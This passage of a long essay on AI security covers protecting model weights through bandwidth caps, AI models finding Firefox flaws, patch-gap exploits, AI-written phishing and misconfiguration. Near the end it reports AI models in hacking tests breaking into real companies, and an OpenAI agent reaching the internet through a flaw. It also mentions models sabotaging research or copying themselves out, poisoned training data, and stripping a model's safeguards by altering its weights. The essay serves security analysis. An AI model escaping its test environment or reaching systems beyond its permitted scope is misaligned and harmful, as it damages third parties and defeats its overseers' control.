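so monitoring that nearly always fails on a given day becomes almost certain to succeed. Independence is a generous assumption, though. If the thief has disguised the leak well enough to fool the monitoring on the first day, the same disguise may work every day after that. The cap is still useful in that case, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. After three years the thief would have the weights, but newer models would probably have made them much less valuable.

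The cap also limits the company's own work. At about six bytes a word, 10 kilobytes a second allows about 1,700 words a second. A thousand AI agents that each wrote 50 words a second would produce 300 kilobytes a second, thirty times the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only the final answers and keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave. If reasoning made up 95 per cent of the text, the answers alone would still need 15 kilobytes a second. The company could also do more of the work inside the enclave, or have the model send out short plans for weaker models to carry out. It will be tempted to raise the cap instead, but at 1 megabyte a second the thief would need less than a fortnight.

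The cap works because the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies will need other controls if this stops being true. The cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets. To delay the ten-page description for a year, the company would have to limit the link to about 82 bytes a day, or one short sentence. Such secrets are also harder to confine. RAND points out that a company can gather its weights in one place, while its knowledge of how to train models is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

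Encryption keys are small secrets too. The draft requires companies to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. A thief who copied one of these drives in transit would need only its key to read the files, and the key could leave the enclave in milliseconds. The company therefore has to protect the key by other means.

### Hostile data and other open questions

A laboratory behind an air gap still has to bring in training data, research papers and code. An attacker can plant text that corrupts any model trained on it, or instructions that trick an AI system into doing harm. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until an automated screen has cleared it. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and that only research breakthroughs could fully deal with the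 threat.

People review what the screen flags, or a sample of it, so a document that fools the screen can enter unread. Reading everything would be impossible. Even if the screen wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of a company's billion incoming documents, its staff would have a million harmless ones to check.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop sabotage, because an attacker can ruin the research without getting anything out. The draft is therefore much more convincing on protecting large models from theft than on protecting research from sabotage. It also leaves for later versions any measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, although most of the defences against spies would hinder such models too.

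Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents without the government's help, or whether even several commercial encryption devices can protect a long-distance link against a state. They ask whether anyone should trust a building that the company's own security chief has certified, and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

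### What AI companies have in place

In a February 2024 talk, a former member of Anthropic's security team guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3 (Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded in April 2025 that most of the leading American companies had improved somewhat since the previous year but were still far from able to withstand a priority attack by a state. They also wrote that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all of them. Outsiders can't check this because Harris and Harris rely largely on people they don't name.

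Companies' published safety frameworks are easier to check, but they contain promises that a company may not have kept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54 per cent. A low score means that outsiders have little to hold the company to, especially where it has promised only to act "as appropriate". It doesn't show that the company is easy to break into, because the criteria cover risk management as a whole.

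Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had introduced ASL-3, the third level of its safety scale, in May 2025 and had found it affordable. The company aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, but says it cannot guarantee any specific level of protection against future attackers. This goal is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole.

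Simple mistakes have also caused security lapses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a wrong setting in its publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model called Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but an attacker would not have needed a billion dollars to exploit any of these lapses. The leading companies are probably near SL3 in some respects and below it in others, and there is no sign that any is close to SL5.

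### Recovering from an attack

For systems that people need to keep running, fast recovery can be as valuable as prevention. The share of the year lost to attacks is

attacks per year × days to recover ÷ 365

A system that suffers one successful attack a year loses about 8 per cent of the year if recovery takes 30 days, and 0.3 per cent if it takes one day. Cutting recovery from 30 days to one saves as much time as stopping 29 attacks out of 30, and may be much easier. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response plans third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness, but not in the top ten for importance.

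An AI company whose model has been tampered with can go back to a clean copy if it notices the tampering. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all internal traffic carrying model outputs, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. The check should detect an attacker secretly swapping or altering the weights, but not a weakness introduced by poisoned training data, because the approved weights would already contain it. If the poisoned data arrived eight months ago, a company would need a copy from before then and would have to repeat the training it had done since.

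The draft standard helps a little here by having companies record which version of the screen cleared each piece of data, so they can rescreen old data when detection improves. Chips may also erase their secrets when they detect tampering.

A defender may also need to replace a defence that has stopped working. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) expect AI to weaken or get around parts of America's existing defences, and they note that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They want defences that can change much faster. SL5 has a milder form of this problem, because engineers must build many of its protections into chips years before anyone uses them. If an attacker finds a flaw in the silicon, the company may have to wait for the next generation of chips to fix it.

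The main objection to relying on recovery is that it cannot undo the theft of a secret. If a model is stolen, the company can only look for how the thief got in, close that route, and warn anyone the model might be used against. Engineers who build systems to survive a break-in therefore have to protect secrets by slowing theft and limiting what a thief can reach.

### Keeping less that is worth stealing

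The simplest way for a company to limit a theft is to store less, by deleting the weights of models it no longer uses and keeping fewer copies of the rest. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 18 per cent with 20 copies and 3 per cent with three. But the company would need a spare copy to recover from sabotage or a fire, so it can't safely keep only one copy.

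Knowledge of methods can be limited in the same way, since an employee can't reveal something she never learned. This too has a drawback, because researchers make progress by hearing about one another's work, and if a company stops its groups from sharing work, two of them may end up solving the same problem.

Selling access to a model also lets rivals collect its answers and use them to train their own models, which is why Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the things to protect. A company could sell a weaker model and keep the best one for its own research, as the draft assumes it might want to. That would protect the best model but deny its benefits to everyone else.

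The most drastic option is for a company not to build a model until it can protect it. Anthropic once promised something close to this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a company that held back alone might fall behind. This argument has some merit, because stopping one company would not make the world safer if a less careful rival soon built the same model. But it is a much better argument for an agreement between companies than for building models that none of them can protect.

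### Cost and delay

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what SL5 would cost. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take five years. If two companies each had $9 billion and only one spent a third of it on security, that company would have $3 billion less than its rival for everything else. This is a strong reason for governments to pay part of the bill or impose the same requirements on everyone. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The American standards agency NIST has published a first draft of its own recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Waiting would also be expensive, since companies can't add this kind of security to buildings and chips they have already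 designed, Harris and Harris argue.

SL5 would also slow research. A researcher who now tries ten small changes a day would manage only two if each had to wait half a working day for testing and a signature. Training one model across several sites might become impossible. A courier who carried a one-terabyte drive between two enclaves every day would move nearly 12 megabytes a second on average, far more than the caps in the table allow, but the two sites would exchange results only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention such daily exchanges as a speculative possibility and ask for better ideas. Some writers worry instead that projects too well protected to sabotage would remove a restraint on rival states.

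Anthropic has begun to measure the cost by running some of its work in prototype environments with extreme security. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its targets, records that in May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to work on more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had listed the controls it needed and started to introduce them. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not focused on the physical security that would go with them.

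Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 security in 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, a company will have the kind of model SL5 is meant to protect at least a year, and perhaps more than two, before that protection is ready.

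## Whether AI can find and fix flaws before attackers use them

An attacker who breaks into a system over a network often starts with a flaw in its software. Even a very strong attacker can run out of ways in if the flaws are few enough for the software's makers to find and fix, but if there are a million, as in Anderson's example, Paddy will always have another one. Anderson's example used to describe large programs better, because the subtlest flaws took scarce and expensive people a long time to find. In 2026 AI models began finding hundreds of them, and the makers of the Firefox web browser announced that defenders finally had a chance to win.

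### How long a zero-day used to last

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody disclosed the flaw behind it. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. The exploits came from a single private source, so these figures may differ for other attackers' stockpiles.

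At that rate, an attacker with one zero-day has an 84 per cent chance of still having it after three years. If defenders could raise the yearly chance of discovery to 50 per cent, that chance would fall to about 13 per cent, and the attacker would have to keep finding or buying replacements.

### Mozilla's search of Firefox

Firefox is a demanding test because it contains decades of old code and has to run whatever a website sends it. Its maker, Mozilla, confines each website to a sandboxed process, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process, a second to escape the sandbox, and sometimes more to get past the operating system's protections.

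Mozilla and Anthropic began searching Firefox for security flaws in February 2026, using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security flaws, 14 of high severity, and fixed them in Firefox 148.

Mozilla then built its own search system, which its engineers describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). They had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and report problems, but too many of the reports were false. The new system lets the model test whether a suspected bug is real. It runs many jobs in parallel, each on a temporary virtual machine and each aimed at one file. Mozilla tells the model that the file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a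 test that triggers it. If the test doesn't make the browser fail, the model can drop the idea and try another. The system discards duplicates, and engineers rate the remaining bugs, fix them and ship the fixes.

In some jobs, the model looks only for ways out of the sandbox. It is allowed to assume that an attacker already controls a website's process, and to change Firefox's code as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many automatically generated inputs, rarely finds such escapes.

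Using an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 flaws that it fixed in Firefox 150 that April. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two flaws it found during this work were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla's releases that month fixed 423 security flaws, including 41 that outsiders had reported. The monthly average in 2025 was 21.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

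Most of the 271 flaws would have helped an attacker take over a computer only if chained with other flaws. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit to find out whether an attacker could use it.

The failed attempts may be as informative as the flaws. Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of repairing each case. Its logs from 2026 show many failed attempts by the model to escape this way. Like the proofs that rule out whole classes of flaw, such a change also protects against attacks that nobody has found yet.

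### The claim that defects are finite

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that until these results, the software industry had fought attackers to a draw. It had given up on eliminating exploits and relied on deterrence by denial, trying to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste one.

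Holley thinks attackers benefited because skilled people could find flaws that machines could not. An attacker could spend months of skilled labour on a single flaw, while the defender had far too much code to examine that way. If a machine can find everything a person can, finding flaws takes little labour for either side, and attackers gain much less from their patience. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not, nor any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley doesn't expect future models to uncover new kinds of flaw that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules they could reason about. He writes that "the defects are finite" and thinks defenders will soon be able to find them all.

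That the number of flaws is finite is the least important part of this argument, since a finite number can still be very large. Defenders need to find the flaws attackers would find, and find them first. Mozilla's first two searches are not very reassuring. Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws, and a few weeks later a stronger model, Mythos Preview, found 12 times as many in the same browser. The first search was far from complete, and an even stronger model might find flaws that the second missed.

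Holley's point about modules is better, because it gives a reason to expect fewer surprises in a browser than in human psychology. But it suggests only that people will understand a flaw once somebody shows it to them, and a flaw that is easy to understand can still be very hard to find.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Engineers can do the same with flaws. Suppose one search finds 200 flaws and another, independent search finds 150, of which 60 were already on the first list. The first search found 60 of the second search's 150, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general,

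total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Together the searches found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different flaws, so about 210 remain.

Fixing 290 of the 500 flaws would set attackers back more than it might appear, because an exploit may need several flaws. An attacker who had picked one of the 500 at random would have a 42 per cent chance of still having it. If his exploit needed a chain of three such flaws, the chance that all three survived would be 0.42³, or about 7 per cent. He could look for replacements among the remaining 210, but he would have to start work again.

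The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same flaws. If the program contained another 500 flaws that neither search could detect, the two lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 500 when the true number was 1,000. The estimate is also too low when some flaws are merely harder to find. If each search finds 70 per cent of 100 easy flaws and 10 per cent of 900 hard ones, each finds 160 and they have 58 in common. The formula then gives about 440 instead of 1,000. The estimate can also be too high. If one team examines only the graphics code and the other only the networking code, their lists will have almost nothing in common, however few flaws there are.

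AI searches probably share blind spots. Developers train their models on much of the same public code and on the same published flaws. Mozilla also relies largely on AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory, to identify high-severity flaws. Two models that depend on such a tool to confirm possible flaws could both miss one that leaks data without misusing memory.

### The count in later releases

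If Firefox's flaws are running out, later searches should find fewer of them, even with stronger models. The published figures are hard to compare because Mozilla changed how it counts flaws. It used to group the memory flaws its own staff found under a few entries in its security notices. As Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains, it now publishes an entry for every flaw.

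| Release or period | Flaws fixed | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 21.5 | All security fixes |
| Firefox 148 | 22 | Only flaws found with Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026, all releases | 423 | All security fixes, including 271 found with Mythos Preview |
| Firefox 159, 27 October 2026 | 167 | All published entries, one per flaw |
| Firefox 161, 24 November 2026 | 110 | All security fixes reported for the release |

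The Firefox 159 figure comes from the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), and the Firefox 161 figure comes from IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules* (2026). Tamindir warns against comparing 167 with the entries for older releases. The April total is a fairer comparison because it also counts individual flaws. Firefox now has a major release every two weeks, so two releases like these would fix between 220 and 334 flaws a month, which is fewer than in April but at least ten times the monthly average for 2025.

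The decline fits Holley's claim but is weak evidence for it. April's total included the first results of a new method applied to decades of old code, and nobody outside Mozilla knows how much effort went into the later searches. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), written by two members of the Firefox team, cautions that such counts are an unreliable measure of security, partly because software makers don't have to register flaws they discover themselves.

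Other details of Firefox 159 suggest that many flaws remained to be found. Mozilla rated 108 of its 167 flaws high, or 65 per cent, almost the same proportion as among the 271 in Firefox 150. The AI company OpenAI reported 41 of the 167, all rated high, and the notice names its AI agent, Codex Security, in 34 of those. The notice for Firefox 158, two weeks earlier, had not mentioned the agent. So a newcomer reported dozens of serious flaws in a browser that Mozilla had been searching with AI since February, though some may have been in recent code. The notice credits each flaw to a single finder, so outsiders can't count how many were found more than once and use that to estimate how many are left.

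In July, Mozilla fixed two critical flaws after someone had published exploit code for them, though Mozilla knew of no attacks that used the flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026).

### New code

Firefox's programmers keep adding code, and some of it contains new flaws. Suppose every release adds k flaws, and the search before each release finds a share f of all the flaws then present. The number left after each search settles at

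remaining = k × (1 − f) ÷ f

If each release adds 20 flaws and is followed by a search, the number left in the browser settles at 80 when each search finds 20 per cent of the flaws present, at 20 when it finds 50 per cent, and at five when it finds 80 per cent. The number never reaches zero unless the search finds everything or the programmers stop making mistakes. But an attacker who needs three flaws that fit together may well fail to find them among five, and those he does find won't last. With an 80 per cent search every two weeks, a flaw has only a 4 per cent chance of surviving a month, whereas Ablon and Bogart measured an average lifespan of 6.9 years.

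The formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find, but if one search misses a flaw, the next is likely to miss it too. Real programs will therefore keep some old flaws that are hard to find. New flaws should be easier to deal with. In May, Mozilla planned to have its system examine each change as programmers submitted it, which would catch some flaws before they reached users.

AI may also increase the number of new flaws. If programmers use it to write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, k doubles and so does the number of flaws remaining. Holley worries in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand. That would undermine his argument that defects are findable, which depends on people being able to reason about the code.

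### From a fix to a protected user

After the Sony attack, Schneier said that nobody knew how to defend against a skilled and motivated attacker. He was much more hopeful about Mozilla's results. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that AI favours defenders, provided that they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

Firefox's source code is public, so a fix usually becomes visible before users receive it. Mozilla has to test the change, release it and wait for people to install it. Meanwhile an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who still has the old version. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap.

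*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They gave GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the visitor only had to load the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

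Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had already spent most of a budget of more than $100,000 on preparing the test environment and running preliminary trials. An attacker would also have some of these initial costs, but could spread them over many versions. Criminals who could never afford a browser exploit under the old system might be able to at these prices.

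The experiment is also evidence about how many flaws remain. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM 5.3 had to combine a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second flaw that Mozilla had not published. Thomas, in *Firefox*, describes the second flaw as previously unknown. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about the same in total but failed. Ament and colleagues do not take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a better model might succeed.

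Mozilla responded on 29 October with a plan to stagger some of its fixes. An attacker may need one flaw to enter the sandboxed process and another to escape it. If the fixes for both are visible at the same time, he can use them to learn about both flaws. If Mozilla publishes them at different times, he can read about the first flaw but has to find the second with fewer clues. Mozilla already holds back some of the tests that accompany fixes, because they can reveal exactly how to trigger a flaw.

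Faster releases also help. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. But if a fix becomes public five days before its release and an exploit takes two days to build, users still can't protect themselves by updating for three days. Keeping source code secret helps only partly, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos Preview can work out what fixes do from Windows's compiled programs.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan objected in 2026 that old devices receive updates late or not at all. Firefox 159, for example, doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or earlier, or on macOS 10.14 or earlier. Mozilla directs owners of those systems to an older version that it will update only until March 2027. After that, each time Mozilla fixes a flaw in code that the two versions share, the fix will reveal to attackers a weakness that those owners can't repair. Owners of abandoned routers and cameras are worse off,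 because they often can't install different software. Finding more flaws can therefore make people with old software less safe, even while it protects people with current software.

A British official warned in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders. The patch gap is the best argument for that forecast. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works once, while a defender has to make sure a fix breaks nothing and then persuade millions of people to install it. The forecast is less convincing for browsers and other software that can be updated automatically.

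### A head start for defenders

Anthropic tried to give defenders a lead by restricting who could use Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations for defensive work. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser, and was reporting them to the software's makers.

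Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reported that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were fixing near-record numbers of flaws, releasing fixes more often, or both.

The lead was short, because in August Z.ai released GLM 5.3 with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic tested the model on a set of known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (summarised in Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic's researchers also gave a smaller version of the model two known flaws, one of them recent, and it chained them into an exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

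Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about open models. But the Epoch AI experiment supports the warning, since Ament and colleagues met no refusals from GLM 5.3 or from any company that hosted it. Even if the model had refused, a user could have weakened its safeguards by altering the weights, as Anthropic's researchers did.

Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in four months in a product that updates itself, but that was far too little time for a manufacturer that has to design a fix, send it to every company that uses its parts, and hope they pass it on. Using GLM 5.3, Anthropic's researchers found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software, where fixes tend to reach users through this slower process.

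Defenders can use open models too. A small company that wasn't invited to join Glasswing can download GLM 5.3 and search its own code for flaws. Its advantage over an attacker is that it knows the code and can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. To fix flaws before an attacker uses them, it largely needs someone with the time to act on the results.

### Attacks on whole networks

A break-in involves more than flaws in a single program. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026 the model completed it in three of ten attempts, the first time any AI had done so, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. In May the institute reported six completions in ten attempts. Part of the increase could be luck because there were so few attempts, but even three successes showed that an AI could carry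 out a long attack without a person directing each step.

The simulated network had no active defenders to watch for an intruder, cut off suspicious accounts or disconnect machines. If defenders had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would have a 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, chance of getting through unnoticed. A model that completed six attempts in ten on the undefended network would then succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. The Next Web also reports that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out attacks on its own against organisations with well-hardened defences.

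But a patient attacker could try again, and an AI can repeat an attack much more cheaply than a team of people can. With a 12 per cent chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would give it a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the defenders learned from the attempts they caught. Fixing software flaws would remove some of the steps the AI could take, but on many networks it could use a stolen password or a wrong setting instead.

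## Whether human error limits every defence

Stolen passwords and wrong settings usually start with someone's mistake, so many security specialists conclude that how secure a system can be depends more on people than on code. Lampson says that security is only as strong as its weakest link, that people are among the links, and that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way to break in. If so, proving a kernel correct strengthens a link that attackers can bypass.

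"Human error" covers four failures. An attacker can deceive an employee into opening a link or giving away a password. An administrator can misconfigure a system without being deceived. An attacker can bribe or threaten an insider, who then does the damage knowingly. Managers can write rules that their staff have to break to get their work done.

### Training people to spot deception

A phishing email is meant to get its reader to open a harmful link or type a password into a fake website. Most large employers respond with training, and UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, tested whether it works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of results covering 19,789 employees.

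The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent everyone a fake phishing email roughly once a month, using ten different emails in all. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. Some pages were interactive and some were plain text, and some discussed the email that had just fooled the reader. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message.

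Across all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. One about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent. Staff also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

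More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed the training in only 24 per cent of visits. People who had completed an interactive session were later 19 per cent less likely to click than people who had seen one without finishing it, though this may be because careful people are more likely to finish. The trial is strong evidence against the training employers actually use, but much weaker evidence about what people could learn if they paid attention.

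Over the eight months, 56 per cent of staff clicked at least once, and employees averaged slightly less than one click each. If the clicks had been spread at random, about 65 per cent of staff would have clicked, which isn't far above the actual figure. Some people are more gullible than others, but the difference is too small for an employer to solve the problem by identifying the most gullible staff.

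An attacker also needs only one click. If he emails 50 people, and each has an independent 12 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 99.8 per cent. Training that cuts each person's chance to 10.3 per cent reduces this to 99.6 per cent.

However, the organisation had set its email filters to let the fake messages through, whereas real phishing emails have to get past the filters. After a click, the attacker may still need a password or a flaw in the browser to break in.

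### Phishing emails written by AI

Training often teaches people to spot phishing by its clumsy writing. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official who sat on the panel reported by Harvard Gazette, said that a vigilant reader could still do this a year earlier, but that those signs had since disappeared.

Measured click rates for AI-written phishing run from under 3 per cent to over 50 per cent, largely because researchers tested different people under different conditions. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the highest. The researchers' software searched the web for information about each volunteer and wrote a personal email. 54 per cent of recipients clicked, the same proportion as for emails by human experts and far above the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. But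 the experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so the true rate could be between about a third and nearly three-quarters. The volunteers had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Small AI models on the researchers' own computers summarised what a web search found about each email address and used the summary to write a personalised message. About 10 per cent of recipients clicked, compared with about 4 per cent for generic emails. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got 24 per cent to click.

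Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate, but part of the difference comes from who received which email. The researchers could not personalise emails to staff with no public information, so these staff made up most of the generic group. They also clicked less often than their colleagues. About 600 staff with public information also received generic emails, and roughly 6 per cent of them clicked. Personalisation raised the click rate by about 70 per cent compared with that group.

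The 10 per cent figure may still be too low an estimate for a real attack. The university had warned its staff and sent them training material a week before the emails began, and *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, predicts that stronger models will do better. On the other hand, the university's spam filter was also set to let these emails through.

The security company Hoxhunt claimed in 2025 that AI had overtaken its human experts at phishing. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) quotes figures in which the click rate for AI-written emails barely changed, from 2.9 per cent in March 2023 to 2.8 per cent two years later. The AI moved ahead because the rate for the human experts fell from 4.2 to 2.3 per cent over the same period.

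The drop in the price of personalised emails is clearer than any change in their persuasiveness. Czybik and colleagues paid about 3 cents for each email and spent $150 in total, or about 45 cents a click. Their human writer worked for nearly half an hour per click. Herley's explanation of why most careless people escape harm depends on individual study being too expensive for attackers, and that protection is weakening.

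Employers can do more about what happens after a user clicks. Ariana Mirian, one of the researchers on the San Diego trial, wants stronger systems that compensate for human error, according to Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn’t enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025). One example is a passkey, a login key stored on the user's device that the browser will use only with the website it was registered for. A user fooled by a fake site has no password to type into it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) objects to calling users the weakest link, because workload, time pressure and an employer's imperfect defences also affect whether they click.

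### Systems that people set up wrongly

Early in 2026 an attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks, mostly without deceiving anyone. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill, apparently motivated by money. The firewalls' owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, protected only by weak or reused passwords. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write their tools. From the firewalls they moved into several organisations' networks, copied complete databases of login details, and tried to reach the backups, as ransomware gangs often do before an attack.

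They failed at almost everything harder. Their notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates and closed unneeded connections. They then moved on to easier targets, as Schneier expects of attackers with no particular victim in mind. They also made a serious set-up mistake of their own by leaving their plans and their victims' data unencrypted on a public server, where Amazon's investigators found both.

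AWS saw no sign that the attackers used a flaw in the firewalls' software, so the campaign supports the claim that people matter more than code. But when hundreds of owners make the same mistake, the product probably makes that mistake too easy. A manufacturer could keep the login page off the internet until the owner sets up a second check besides the password. Lampson argued for this kind of simplicity, wanting ordinary users to choose between only three levels of access: me, my group and the world.

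Experts make set-up mistakes as well. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that an AI model had broken into real organisations during a test of its hacking skills. All three had worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment, but some environments had a working internet connection.

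Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026), and Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* gives details from unnamed sources. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) includes Google's account.

| Model | What it reached | Effect |
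|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 15 real systems that ran harmful software it had put online | Took a security company's login details and used them to get further into its systems |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke in, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
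| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | One company | Changed the company's internal systems, according to one of Mann's sources |
| Gemini (Google) | Three companies | Entered protected systems; Google says it did no damage |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the Meta and Anthropic cases from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent got onto the internet by itself through an unknown flaw.

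Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A mistake this rare is easy to miss. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. The companies shared a supplier, so a similar mistake could affect all three.

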